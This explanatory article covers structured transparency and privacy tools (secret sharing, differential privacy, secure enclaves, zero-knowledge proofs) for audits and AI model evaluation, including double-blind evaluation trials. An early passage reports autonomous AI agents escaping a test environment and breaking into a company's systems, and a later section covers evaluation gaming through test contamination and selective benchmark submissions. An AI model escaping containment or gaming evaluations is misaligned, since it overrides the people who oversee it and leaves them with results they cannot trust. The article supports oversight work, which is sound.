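# Structured transparency and the trade-off between privacy and oversight

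## The choice between oversight and privacy, and the 2020 proposal

Structured transparency is a framework for setting and enforcing rules about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. Researchers around the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and OpenMined, an organisation that builds open-source privacy software, published it in December 2020. It addresses the problem that anyone checking on another party usually has to see much more than the one fact at issue, and can misuse the rest.

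Tax collection is an example. In 2013 the Estonian Tax and Customs Board estimated that the country was losing more than 220 million euros a year to evasion of value-added tax, which a firm pays roughly on the difference between its sales and its costs. A common trick was to leave sales to other companies off the tax return. Auditors caught this by comparing a suspect firm's books with those of its trading partners, but checking a single year's risky transactions this way would have taken 11 years, according to Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. The government therefore drafted a law that would make firms report, every month, their invoices with any partner with whom they did more than 1,000 euros of business, so that software could match each declared sale to a declared purchase.

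Firms objected. The Estonian Traders Association worried about the security of this "super database" because the tax board had high staff turnover, and an officer could copy the data and take it into a business career. The president vetoed the law that December, partly because of the danger of "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets". Bogdanov and colleagues, who worked at the software company Cybernetica, then built a prototype that would calculate fraud-risk scores from encrypted invoices and show the tax board only the scores. The board's representatives accepted that this protected firms better than current technology could. But they worried that the prototype would need an estimated ten days to process a month of invoices, whereas the board was processing its returns in three, and that the board would have to disclose its fraud-detection methods to the other organisations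 running the system. The president let an amended law through, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted database.

An outside tester of a secret AI model is in much the same position as the tax auditor. The tester can find some dangers by typing in questions and reading the answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers who can also examine a model's internal workings are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. But deeper access can let a tester work out commercial secrets, such as the model's size and architecture, and a malicious tester could use a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. Companies have been cautious about how much access they allow. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made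 public* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take proprietary information to rivals.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call the conflict between oversight and privacy unresolved and give a recent example. Autonomous OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

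### What the framework proposes

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, start from the common view that society must choose between benefiting from the analysis of sensitive data and keeping the data private. They use "structured transparency" for the goal of allowing productive uses of information without allowing misuse. They analyse information flows, in which information passes from those who hold it, through any computation, to those who receive a result. Examples include filing a tax return and sending the score from a safety test to a regulator.

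Some such arrangements are very old. In a secret ballot, officials learn how many votes each candidate received and which citizens turned out, but not who voted for whom. A sealed envelope lets a postal worker carry a letter without reading it. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds that the signature identifies the writer to the recipient, and an unbroken wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the letter on the way.

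The bomb-sniffing dog example comes from a 2018 talk by Garfinkel, who co-wrote the framework. A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything else inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a dog, the officer opens the bag only if the dog barks. The owner can also check on the officer, because anyone nearby can hear whether the dog barked.

Even hostile states have made arrangements of this kind. *Security without Dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which let each other inspect their missile sites but limited how often inspectors could come and what they could see. Each side could confirm that the other was following an arms agreement, and each kept most of its military secrets.

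The framework owes much to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), the book that sets out the theory, Nissenbaum argues that people care less about whether information moves than about whether it "flows appropriately". What counts as appropriate depends on the norms of a particular part of life, such as medicine or friendship. In a later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum specifies a norm by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it passes.

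When a citizen reports earnings to the US tax authority, the citizen is both the subject and the sender, the authority is the recipient, the information is an income figure, and the transmission principle is that the law compels disclosure. Nissenbaum sees no trade-off of privacy here, because the flow is appropriate. If a clerk gave the same figure to the citizen's employer, the recipient would be different and the norm would no longer cover the flow. On Nissenbaum's account, people who talk of trading privacy for security or convenience have tacitly defined privacy as secrecy.

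Defining privacy as appropriate flow removes part of the dilemma, and it is a fair point against anyone who treats every disclosure as a loss. It would not have reassured the Estonian firms, who could have agreed that a tax board may properly read invoices and still have feared that an officer would leave with a copy, because a norm against misuse does not prevent it. Trask and colleagues focus on enforcement. They also apply the idea of appropriate flow beyond the personal information that Nissenbaum's theory covers, to information such as a bank's credit-scoring algorithm.

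Trask and colleagues separate ends from means, and their framework deals only with means. It addresses how to make sure that a tax board sees exactly what everyone agreed it should see, but not whether that should be every firm's invoices or only those of suspect firms. They describe the tools as "morally agnostic". In their example, a company trains an algorithm on its users' online activity under perfect encryption, then uses what it has learned to manipulate them. The users would be worse off even though every technical guarantee held. Who gets to choose the ends is a separate dispute, which critics of the framework have taken up.

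### Four obstacles

If the right flow is often easy to describe, why is it so hard to get? Bluemke and colleagues list four obstacles.

The Estonian traders had noticed the copy problem. Once someone receives a piece of information, no technical limit stops them from passing it on or using it for something else. Anyone thinking of sharing therefore has to guess how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do, and will refuse if the expected harm exceeds the benefit. The difficulty grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of n parties has n(n − 1) sharing relationships, according to a revised introduction to the framework reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Structured transparency*. Two firms that exchange data have two such relationships to settle, one in each direction, while ten firms have ninety.

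The bundling problem is that people often cannot share one fact without revealing others. A barman needs to know whether a customer is old enough to drink, but the driver's licence that proves this also shows the customer's name, address, height and eye colour. Showing only the date of birth, cut out of the card, would not work, because the rest of the card, especially the photograph, connects the date to the customer. Surveillance video has the same problem, because a guard who reviews an evening's footage to find one theft also sees who met whom and when they left.

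The edit problem is that the recipient of a record cannot tell whether the holder altered it before sending it. A firm can delete an invoice, and an AI company can submit one model for audit and then deploy a modified one. Bluemke and colleagues also mention the screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that spread on Twitter. Some were doctored, and the confusion obscured real faults in the product.

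The bundling and editing problems are hard to solve together. Redacting a document removes facts the reader doesn't need, but the reader then has to trust whoever redacted it. Sharing the whole document lets the reader check one part against another, but it also reveals everything in it. The external investigators at OpenAI faced this problem because the company they were investigating could decide which non-public details their readers would see.

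The usual solution is a third party whom both sides trust. For example, an accountant reads the full books and certifies the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for AI companies, in which auditors would read the unredacted safety information and attest that the redactions in the public version were reasonable. This can work well, but the third party now knows more than anyone else outside the company. It could misuse what it has seen, so someone has to oversee it, and that overseer needs access as well. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

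Garfinkel told his audience that analysts at the US National Security Agency had looked up their partners and former partners often enough for the practice to get a nickname, LoveInt. Reuters reported that one proposal in the 2026 talks between AI companies and their evaluators was for company employees to observe the evaluators as they worked. That might prevent leaks, but it would also put the people under review in the room with their reviewers.

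### From the first version to the revision

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed the name "structured transparency". Garfinkel's 2018 talk already contained much of the argument, including the hope that cryptography would let investigators search records without collecting them. Garfinkel cited the Estonian prototype as an example and believed the government had since put it to use. The account by Bogdanov and colleagues does not support this. It ends with the board building the unencrypted system and agreeing only to consider the technique for future projects.

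Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe published the first version of the paper on 15 December 2020. Its abstract lists copying, bundling and recursive oversight as the fundamental problems, and does not mention editing. A revision in March 2024 added Drexler, Teddy Collins, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac as authors. In the new abstract, Trask and colleagues trace many of the concerns about sharing information to the copy problem, and say the other three problems, which now include editing, make it worse. They also state that the copy problem is "not solvable". Tools can still reduce the occasions for copying. An overseer who receives only a risk score can copy that score, but not the accounts of every firm in the country.

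### What it could mean to dissolve the trade-off

The paper's title refers to going "beyond" privacy trade-offs, which can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, the conflict disappears because an overseer learns exactly what oversight requires and the overseen party loses nothing else. A detection dog that never made a mistake would come close to this.

On the weaker reading, better tools allow more oversight with the same loss of privacy, or the same oversight with less. If police search 1,000 bags at random for one bomb, they must open 900 to have a 90 per cent chance of finding it. With a dog that detects nine bombs in ten and barks by mistake at two harmless bags in a hundred, they have the same chance and expect to open about 21 bags. Economists call the set of best available combinations a Pareto frontier. At any point on it, getting more of one good thing means giving up some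 of another. The dog shifts the frontier a long way, but about twenty innocent people still have their belongings searched, and police who insist on certainty still have to open every bag.

The wording of the 2020 paper supports the weaker reading. In the abstract, Trask and colleagues call the barriers "less fundamental than they often appear" and write that new technologies "may substantially reduce" the trade-offs in several domains. In the body, they describe expanding the Pareto frontier between privacy and performance. Garfinkel had said in 2018 that it seemed implausible to deny that such trade-offs exist.

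When a tool improves the trade-off between privacy and oversight, people can use it to gain more of either. Police with a sniffer dog can open fewer bags at the same station, or they can use dogs at every station in the country, which may leave the public with no more privacy than before.

The example of the bomb-sniffing dog does not fit every case, because it relies on a bomb being easy to tell apart from the other things in a bag. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If a training method is both the trade secret and the reason for concern, an evaluator who has to understand the method will learn the secret.

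## Five guarantees and the technologies behind them

Suppose three AI developers want the public to know how many serious incidents their systems caused last year, but none of them wants to reveal its own number. Developer A had 12, developer B had 7 and developer C had 20, so the total to publish is 39. An accountant could add up the numbers for them, but would then know all three.

Trask and colleagues break the task of arranging such a flow into five guarantees: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification and flow governance. Not every flow needs all of them. Their smart electricity meter example leaves out both kinds of verification because nobody gains by falsifying a reading. The incident count needs all five because each developer has something to hide and a reason to report a low number.

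### Input privacy

Input privacy means that those who process information do not learn it. A sealed envelope achieves this for a letter. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result, such as the sum of three numbers, while each keeps its input hidden. Its simplest form is additive secret sharing.

The developers choose three servers run by different organisations. They do all their sums modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. Developer A picks two random numbers, 45 and 81, then works out the third, 86, which brings the sum to 212, or 12 modulo 100. A sends one of these "shares" to each server, and B and C do the same with their own counts.

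| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 45 | 81 | 86 | 12 |
| Developer B | 30 | 52 | 25 | 7 |
| Developer C | 64 | 9 | 47 | 20 |
| Subtotal modulo 100 | 39 | 42 | 58 | 39 |

Each server adds up the shares in its column and publishes the subtotal. The three subtotals come to 139, which is 39 modulo 100, the true total. (It is a coincidence that the first server's subtotal is also 39.)

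No one who runs a single server learns any developer's count. Even someone who controlled servers 1 and 2 would have only two of developer A's shares, 45 and 81. The missing share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so A's count could also be any number in that range. Real systems use a much larger modulus, because with a modulus of 100, a total of 139 would also come out as 39.

Engineers at Cisco, Cloudflare, Google and the Internet Security Research Group are writing a specification for systems of this kind, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), which was still a draft in August 2026. It is meant for uses such as measuring which parts of a health app people open. The individual numbers stay hidden as long as at least one server's operator is honest. The specification covers statistics that can be computed from sums, including averages,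 histograms and linear regression. Many other programs have to multiply secret numbers together, which requires the servers to exchange messages at every step, so the network becomes the bottleneck.

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The developers encrypt their counts with the same public key, and the server adds the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is an encrypted 39 that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt. That person could also decrypt the separate counts, so dividing the key is safer. In SCRAM, a system that MIT researchers built for pooling data on cyberattacks, each firm must use its own key to help decrypt the result, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*.

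Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of OpenMined's software in which one party's neural network classified another party's encrypted images of handwritten digits. Classification took 4.17 seconds. Letting the owner of the images run part of the network unencrypted cut this to 97 milliseconds, but a network can be stolen if too much of it is handed over.

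A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The developers would send encrypted counts into the enclave, where ordinary software would decrypt and add them, and only the total would come out. For large computations, this option adds much less computing overhead than the others. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues), a report by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, cites a slowdown of under 5 per cent for enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. But the secrecy depends on the hardware, and attackers have extracted secrets from earlier enclaves by methods such as inducing faults in the chip.

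### Output privacy

None of these methods provides output privacy, the guarantee that people who receive a result cannot infer the inputs from it. Developers A and B can add their own counts, 12 and 7, subtract the sum from the total of 39, and learn that C had 20. If a fourth developer joins late and the total for the same year rises to 52, anyone who saw both totals can work out that the newcomer had 13.

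Removing names from data is not enough to guarantee privacy. OpenMined's course lesson *Structured transparency* gives the example of film ratings that Netflix released without its users' names. Researchers identified some of the users by comparing the ratings with those posted on the film site IMDb.

Differential privacy instead adds measured random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one contributor. The definition goes back to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues in 2006. As *Formally Private Definitions, Fundamental Mechanisms, and Algorithms* sets it out, a procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

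Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.5, a single record can make a result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. The same limit applies to the probability of any consequence of publishing the result, such as an insurer raising a developer's premium.

A common way to meet the definition is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale is

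scale = sensitivity / ε

where the sensitivity is the most that one record can change the true answer. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the noise, is √2 times the scale.

The amount of noise therefore depends on what the developers treat as a record. If a record is one incident, the sensitivity is 1, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. The published total will fall between 36 and 42 about three times in four, which is close enough to be useful. But A and B can still subtract their 19 and conclude that C had roughly 20 incidents. C wanted to hide that number, and the noise only hides whether any particular incident took place.

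To hide a developer's whole count, the noise has to cover the largest difference one developer could make to the total. If a count may lie anywhere between 0 and 30, the sensitivity is 30, the scale is 60 and the standard deviation is about 85. If the true total is 39, the published total could easily be −20 or 110, which is useless. Raising ε to 5 would reduce the standard deviation to 8.5, but it would leave very little guarantee, because a result could be up to 148 times as likely under one count as under another.

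The same noise would matter little in a large group. If 1,000 firms had a total of 13,000 incidents, a standard deviation of 85 would be less than 1 per cent of the total. This only works if somebody can add the noise once, to the total. If the firms trusted nobody to do that, each would have to add noise to its own count before sending it, and the combined error would have a standard deviation of about 2,700, or a fifth of the total. Multi-party computation avoids this because the servers can add the noise to the total without seeing any firm's count.

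Repeated questions weaken the protection. Someone who received 100 noisy versions of the same total could average them and cancel out most of the noise. The epsilons of successive releases add up, so data holders set a "privacy budget", a maximum for their sum. If the 1,000 firms wanted to publish 12 totals in a year and stay within 0.5 overall, each release would need 12 times as much noise, and the error on a total of 13,000 would grow to about 8 per cent. Epsilons also add up across organisations. In OpenMined's example, two hospitals that each release 20 epsilon's worth of information about the same patient have together released 40.

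SCRAM's first computation, for example, pooled data on 50 security incidents from seven large firms, and the firms learned which failures had cost them most. The encryption kept each firm's data from the researchers and the other firms. But in the MIT thesis *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty (2024) showed that the published totals revealed sensitive information about individual firms. Magrefty did this with linear programming, a method for finding values that satisfy a set of constraints. Magrefty also found existing privacy techniques inadequate for such small datasets and proposed two others. One turns each count into a series of yes-or-no questions that firms answer with some randomness, and the other groups similar values and publishes only summaries of the groups.

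SCRAM's developers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 firms. They told Help Net Security, in *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, that a larger sample would make the size of a single loss less likely to leak. They also said that many firms had wanted to see the first results before contributing. This is awkward because the first firms to join get the weakest protection.

So output privacy still involves a trade-off, which is harshest when there are few parties to oversee. Gary Howarth, a scientist at NIST, the US standards agency, who co-wrote its guidelines on differential privacy, says that small groups "tend to stand out more" and may need more noise. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers. They could publish a less precise result than the exact total, such as only that it was above 30, but A and B would still learn that C had at least 12.

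### Input verification

So far, the developers have had to trust one another's counts. Input verification lets the recipient check where the inputs came from or whether they have a stated property.

A digital signature deals with the first of these. The sender's software reduces a file to a number, called a hash, that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter. The sender then signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Web browsers rely on this when they show a padlock. If developer C signs its shares, nobody can alter them on the way or send false ones in C's name without detection.

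But C could sign a report of 3 incidents when there were 20, and the signature would prove only that the report came from C. That has some value, because an investigator who later found the real figure could hold C responsible for the false one.

C could also submit 95, which is outside the permitted range. The total would be 12 + 7 + 95 = 114, which appears as 14 modulo 100, and the servers could not detect this because shares of 95 look just like shares of 20. Barnes and colleagues prevent this by having each participant send a proof along with its shares. The servers check the proof together and reject any number outside the permitted range without learning what it was.

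Zero-knowledge proofs convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, are different. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether the balls were swapped, while someone who is guessing will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million, and after all 20 rounds the friend still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographers build similar tests out of arithmetic, which could let a customer in a bar prove that an official authority had certified them as old enough to drink, without showing a date of birth or an address.

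A range check would still accept C's false 3. A stronger proof could show that the count matches a log of incidents signed by an independent party, such as a customer or a cloud provider. No proof can detect an incident that nobody recorded. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued* concedes that "you cannot invent trust out of nowhere", but suggests that people who have used a hidden dataset could sign reviews of it, so that confidence builds over time.

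### Output verification

Even if every count is reported honestly, a server's operator can tamper with the sum. The operator of server 2 could publish 32 instead of 42, and the total would fall from 39 to 29. Output verification lets the recipient check that the agreed computation was carried out.

Secret sharing alone does not guarantee that the result is correct. In the design by Barnes and colleagues, one honest operator is enough to keep the inputs private, but whoever collects the result has to trust every operator to calculate correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove the need for that trust. Each operator would publish a proof that its subtotal is the sum of the shares it received, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the shares. The difficulty is the amount of computation required. OpenMined's lesson applies the same idea to elections, where each voter could confirm that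 the final tally included their vote, but says that doing this for a whole country would be extremely challenging.

Enclaves offer a less demanding check called attestation, a signed statement, rooted in the hardware, that identifies the software an enclave is running. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the process in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The parties first read and approve the code. A key in the hardware then signs each layer of software, from the startup firmware to the program itself, and a verification service checks the signatures. The parties send their data only if everything matches what they approved.

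Both methods can show that the agreed program ran, but not that it was a good program. If the developers had agreed to count only incidents that caused an injury, the total could mislead the public even though the proof was valid.

Trask and colleagues point out that combining input privacy with output verification would let a tax auditor test accounts for fraud without seeing them, learn only the result, and know that the test ran properly.

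### Flow governance

Flow governance is control over who may approve or change an information flow. Without it, the developers could agree to release a total this year and find next year that somebody had used the stored shares to look up C's count.

Secret sharing already gives them some of this control. All three servers must cooperate to reveal the total or any single count, so each operator can block access. A contract can only punish an operator who breaks the rules, but secret sharing prevents an operator acting alone from revealing the data. The protection fails if all three operators collude.

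A veto also lets one operator block a legitimate result, even by accident. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its own online election in November 2025. Three trustees each held part of the key, opening the result required all three parts, and one trustee had lost his. The association decided to rerun the election and let any two of the three trustees open the result.

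Threshold schemes of this kind use simple geometry. To share the number 12, take a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 12, such as y = 12 + 5x, and give the three trustees the points (1, 17), (2, 22) and (3, 27). Any two points fix the line and therefore reveal the 12. A single point reveals nothing if the arithmetic wraps around as it did in the incident count, because lines through that point can cross the axis at every possible height. The trustees can now recover the number even if one share is lost, but two of them can also collude to recover it without the third.

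Cryptography can enforce whichever rule the parties choose, but it doesn't determine who gets a share. If the three developers ran all the servers themselves, they could agree to suppress an embarrassing total, and a regulator without a share could do nothing about it through the system.

### Which obstacles the tools ease

Input privacy eases the copy problem, since people cannot copy counts they never see. It also removes the accountant who knows everything, which solves part of the recursive oversight problem. Flow governance addresses more of that problem by dividing power among several overseers. OpenMined calls secret sharing "a genuine solution" here, but it works only while enough shareholders refuse to collude.

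Differential privacy mainly addresses bundling, because it separates a fact about the group from facts about its members. Zero-knowledge proofs also help with bundling, by letting someone prove one fact from a document while keeping the rest hidden. Signatures address the edit problem while records are on their way to the recipient, and attestation and proofs of computation address it during processing. None of these can detect that a record was false from the start.

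Whoever receives the flow's final output can still copy it. That matters little for a total that the developers wanted to publish. But if a regulator needs to know that developer C had 20 incidents, C has to disclose that number, and only the law and the regulator's good conduct will then keep the regulator from passing it on.

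## Proposed uses in AI governance and what the trials showed

In 2023, Bluemke and colleagues proposed something like the invented example of the incident count, as part of one of five uses they set out for AI governance. They suggested that organisations could pool reports of AI accidents without revealing who sent each one, while still proving that the sender was, for instance, an employee of a particular company.

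The use discussed at most length is outside scrutiny of frontier models, the most capable ones. Researchers would run agreed tests on a model they could not copy and would receive proof of which version they had tested. For an especially sensitive model, several parties, such as a funder and a group representing vulnerable people, might have to approve each study.

Bluemke and colleagues also propose a public registry of audited models, because a company could pass an audit with one model and deploy another. Customers would receive cryptographic evidence that their answers came from a model on the registry. Another proposal is to monitor safety without reading users' conversations. For example, the maker of a therapy app could check that its model followed the guidelines without learning what any patient typed or what the model replied.

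The other two proposed uses are shared control and private regulation. Organisations that had pooled their data or computing power to build a model could share control of it, so that none of them could sell it and keep the profits. Governments could also rely on a market of private regulators, an idea from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. Bluemke and colleagues imagine a network through which different groups submit tests that run on the developer's own computers. Someone building an education app could then check that the exact version of the model they were using had passed a test for use with children.

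In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler proposes uses well beyond AI companies, such as detecting bomb plots or bioterrorism without mass surveillance. AI programs inside a secure boundary would search large amounts of raw data but report only specific threats. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case and would need strong evidence to get more information, much as a court grants a subpoena. An agency with a small "query budget" could not follow a whole population. But the search program would process all the raw data, so the public would have to trust that it reports nothing else. Drexler lists trust among the main difficulties, along with complexity and reliability.

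Drexler also thinks that rival states could agree to more kinds of inspection if they could control more exactly what each inspection revealed. Besides missile-site visits, the precedents include satellite views of missile silos and surveillance flights with restricted cameras. (Drexler describes the flights as an agreement with the Soviet Union, but the Open Skies treaty dates from 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.)

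### Which uses anyone has tried

The published trials all concern outside scrutiny, but parts of two other uses are starting to appear in commercial products. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes services in which customers send encrypted prompts to an enclave, and only the code inside can read them. Customers can check the enclave's attestation before they send anything, and auditors can review it later. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing such a service.

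That provides much of what is needed to prove that a deployed model is the audited one, although somebody still has to audit the model and publish the approved version's fingerprint. It helps less with safety monitoring. Private inference hides conversations from the provider, so monitoring is harder unless the provider also builds a monitor that runs inside the enclave and reports only violations. Selling an enclave service also doesn't show that a provider is trustworthy. Miller reports that a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see who would use them, and that a company that routes prompts to many providers then cut off three of those providers. One of the three apparently ran only enclave-based services.

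Drexler's domestic system is still only an outline, though banks and census offices already use some of its components. Verification between states is still being discussed at research meetings. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how to produce evidence about AI systems from training to deployment. International coordination was one of the longer-term questions.

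### Why testing is the main case

When an evaluator tests a developer's AI model, each side has something to keep secret from the other. The developer protects the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run it, sell it or remove its safeguards. The evaluator protects its questions because a developer that has seen them can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. A good score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student who has peeked at the exam paper.

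Researchers have found signs that test data often leaks into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. It also cites a study by Schaeffer and others in which contamination raised scores, and raised them more in larger models.

Keeping the questions secret would not prevent every kind of gaming. Trask and colleagues also mention a company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best result. It could have done that without seeing the questions in advance. An evaluator would have to limit the number of attempts to prevent this.

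Usually the evaluator sends its questions to the developer's servers and relies on a promise that nobody will retain them. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model's weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. The problem is becoming more pressing as outside testing grows. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in autumn 2026.

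Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a trustworthy evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides, and that current practice neglects the evaluator's. They list what each side wants to keep secret and what it needs from the other.

| | Wants to keep secret | Needs from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, training methods and data, details of safeguards | Assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and has good security |
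| Evaluator | Questions, methods, scoring metrics | The exact version of the model, access without safeguards, sometimes its internals or training data |

In their notation, P is the set of things a party wants to keep private and R is the set of things it requires, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P_M and R_E overlap, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. The problem is *mutual* if P_E and R_M also overlap. This second overlap is less direct, because the owner doesn't need to read the evaluator's questions. But it wants to know that the evaluator is not misusing the model, and the simplest way to find out is to watch what the evaluator does.

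Evaluators may need to keep their methods secret, as well as their questions. Volkswagen programmed cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Bucknall and colleagues think this would have been harder if the company had known less about the test procedure. An AI developer could do something similar without its model having to detect the test, because developers usually know when an evaluation is taking place.

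Some developers offer not to retain certain customers' data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, since testing is voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse. Most technical proposals also favored the developer. Several used zero-knowledge proofs to protect the model but assumed that its owner could watch the whole audit.

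Secrecy on the evaluator's side has drawbacks. The public may need to see how evaluators work to judge whether they are any good, and developers often know best how to test their own models. After an outside group tested one of Anthropic's models, the company's staff wrote that they could have helped the group find more concerning behaviour had they known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that closer collaboration can make an evaluation more effective but less independent. They would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if evaluators sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. To support public trust, they suggest that an independent body accredit evaluators and that secrecy be strictest for questions that bear on national security.

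### The Christchurch Call, 2023: privacy for the company

The first of the three main trials protected only the company. It came out of the Christchurch Call, a partnership of governments and technology companies formed after a gunman livestreamed his 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. One of the Call's projects aimed to let independent researchers study the algorithms that recommend content online. In early 2023, Bluemke and colleagues described a plan for the researchers to use OpenMined's software, PySyft, to examine recommendation systems at Twitter and Microsoft.

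In the 2023 trial, researchers ran code on recommendation data from Dailymotion, a French video site, without ever seeing the data. With PySyft, a researcher writes a program to answer a question and submits it to the company. If the company approves, the program runs on the company's data and the researcher receives the result. This eases the copy problem for the viewing records.

But the company could see everything the researchers were doing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the method OpenMined published that year required the owner to read and approve all audit code. That may be acceptable when researchers want a statistic about last month's recommendations, since the company can't change those after reading the question, but it would ruin a test that depends on surprise. The trial also didn't solve the edit problem, because researchers who never see the records are unlikely to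 notice that some are missing.

### Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, 2024: a rehearsal with public data

The following year Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used PySyft to rehearse a test, with Anthropic as the developer and the institute as the evaluator. They used a GPU enclave, which extends the sealed area to the graphics processors that run AI models, so that neither side had to send its material to the other.

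The trial used public material, so neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI made public in 2019, stood in for a commercial model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for secret questions. The two sides checked the enclave's attestation, sent in the model and the questions, and received the result. The joint process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and doing the computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 per cent.

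The procedure worked, and for a job this small, computing was not the slow part. Five questions to GPT-2, an old model, could not reveal anything about safety and put little strain on the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluator could also see the model's architecture, though not its weights. That does no harm with GPT-2, but developers of current models treat architecture as a trade secret. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the exercise "did not accomplish the central milestone", which was for two organisations to protect material that was actually confidential.

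### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2026: real secrets on both sides

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that it and its partners had reached that milestone. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. AVERI, the non-profit auditing institute that led *Frontier AI Auditing*, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

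In the participants' joint report, Trask and colleagues describe a seven-step procedure. The two sides first prepare their material and agree to work together. One of them then launches the enclave and pays for it, which gives that side the power to switch it off but no other privilege. Both check the enclave's attestation. If their programs must fit together closely, they can exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to write code against. Each side then uploads its real material and code and reviews the other's code. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to the recipients they agreed on.

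The hardest part is reviewing the code, because the code that runs Gemini also contains trade secrets. If Google hides it, the evaluator can't tell whether it copies the questions and sends them out of the enclave. Computer scientists often illustrate secure computation with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires don't have this problem, because both can read the short program that compares the balances and be sure that it does nothing else.

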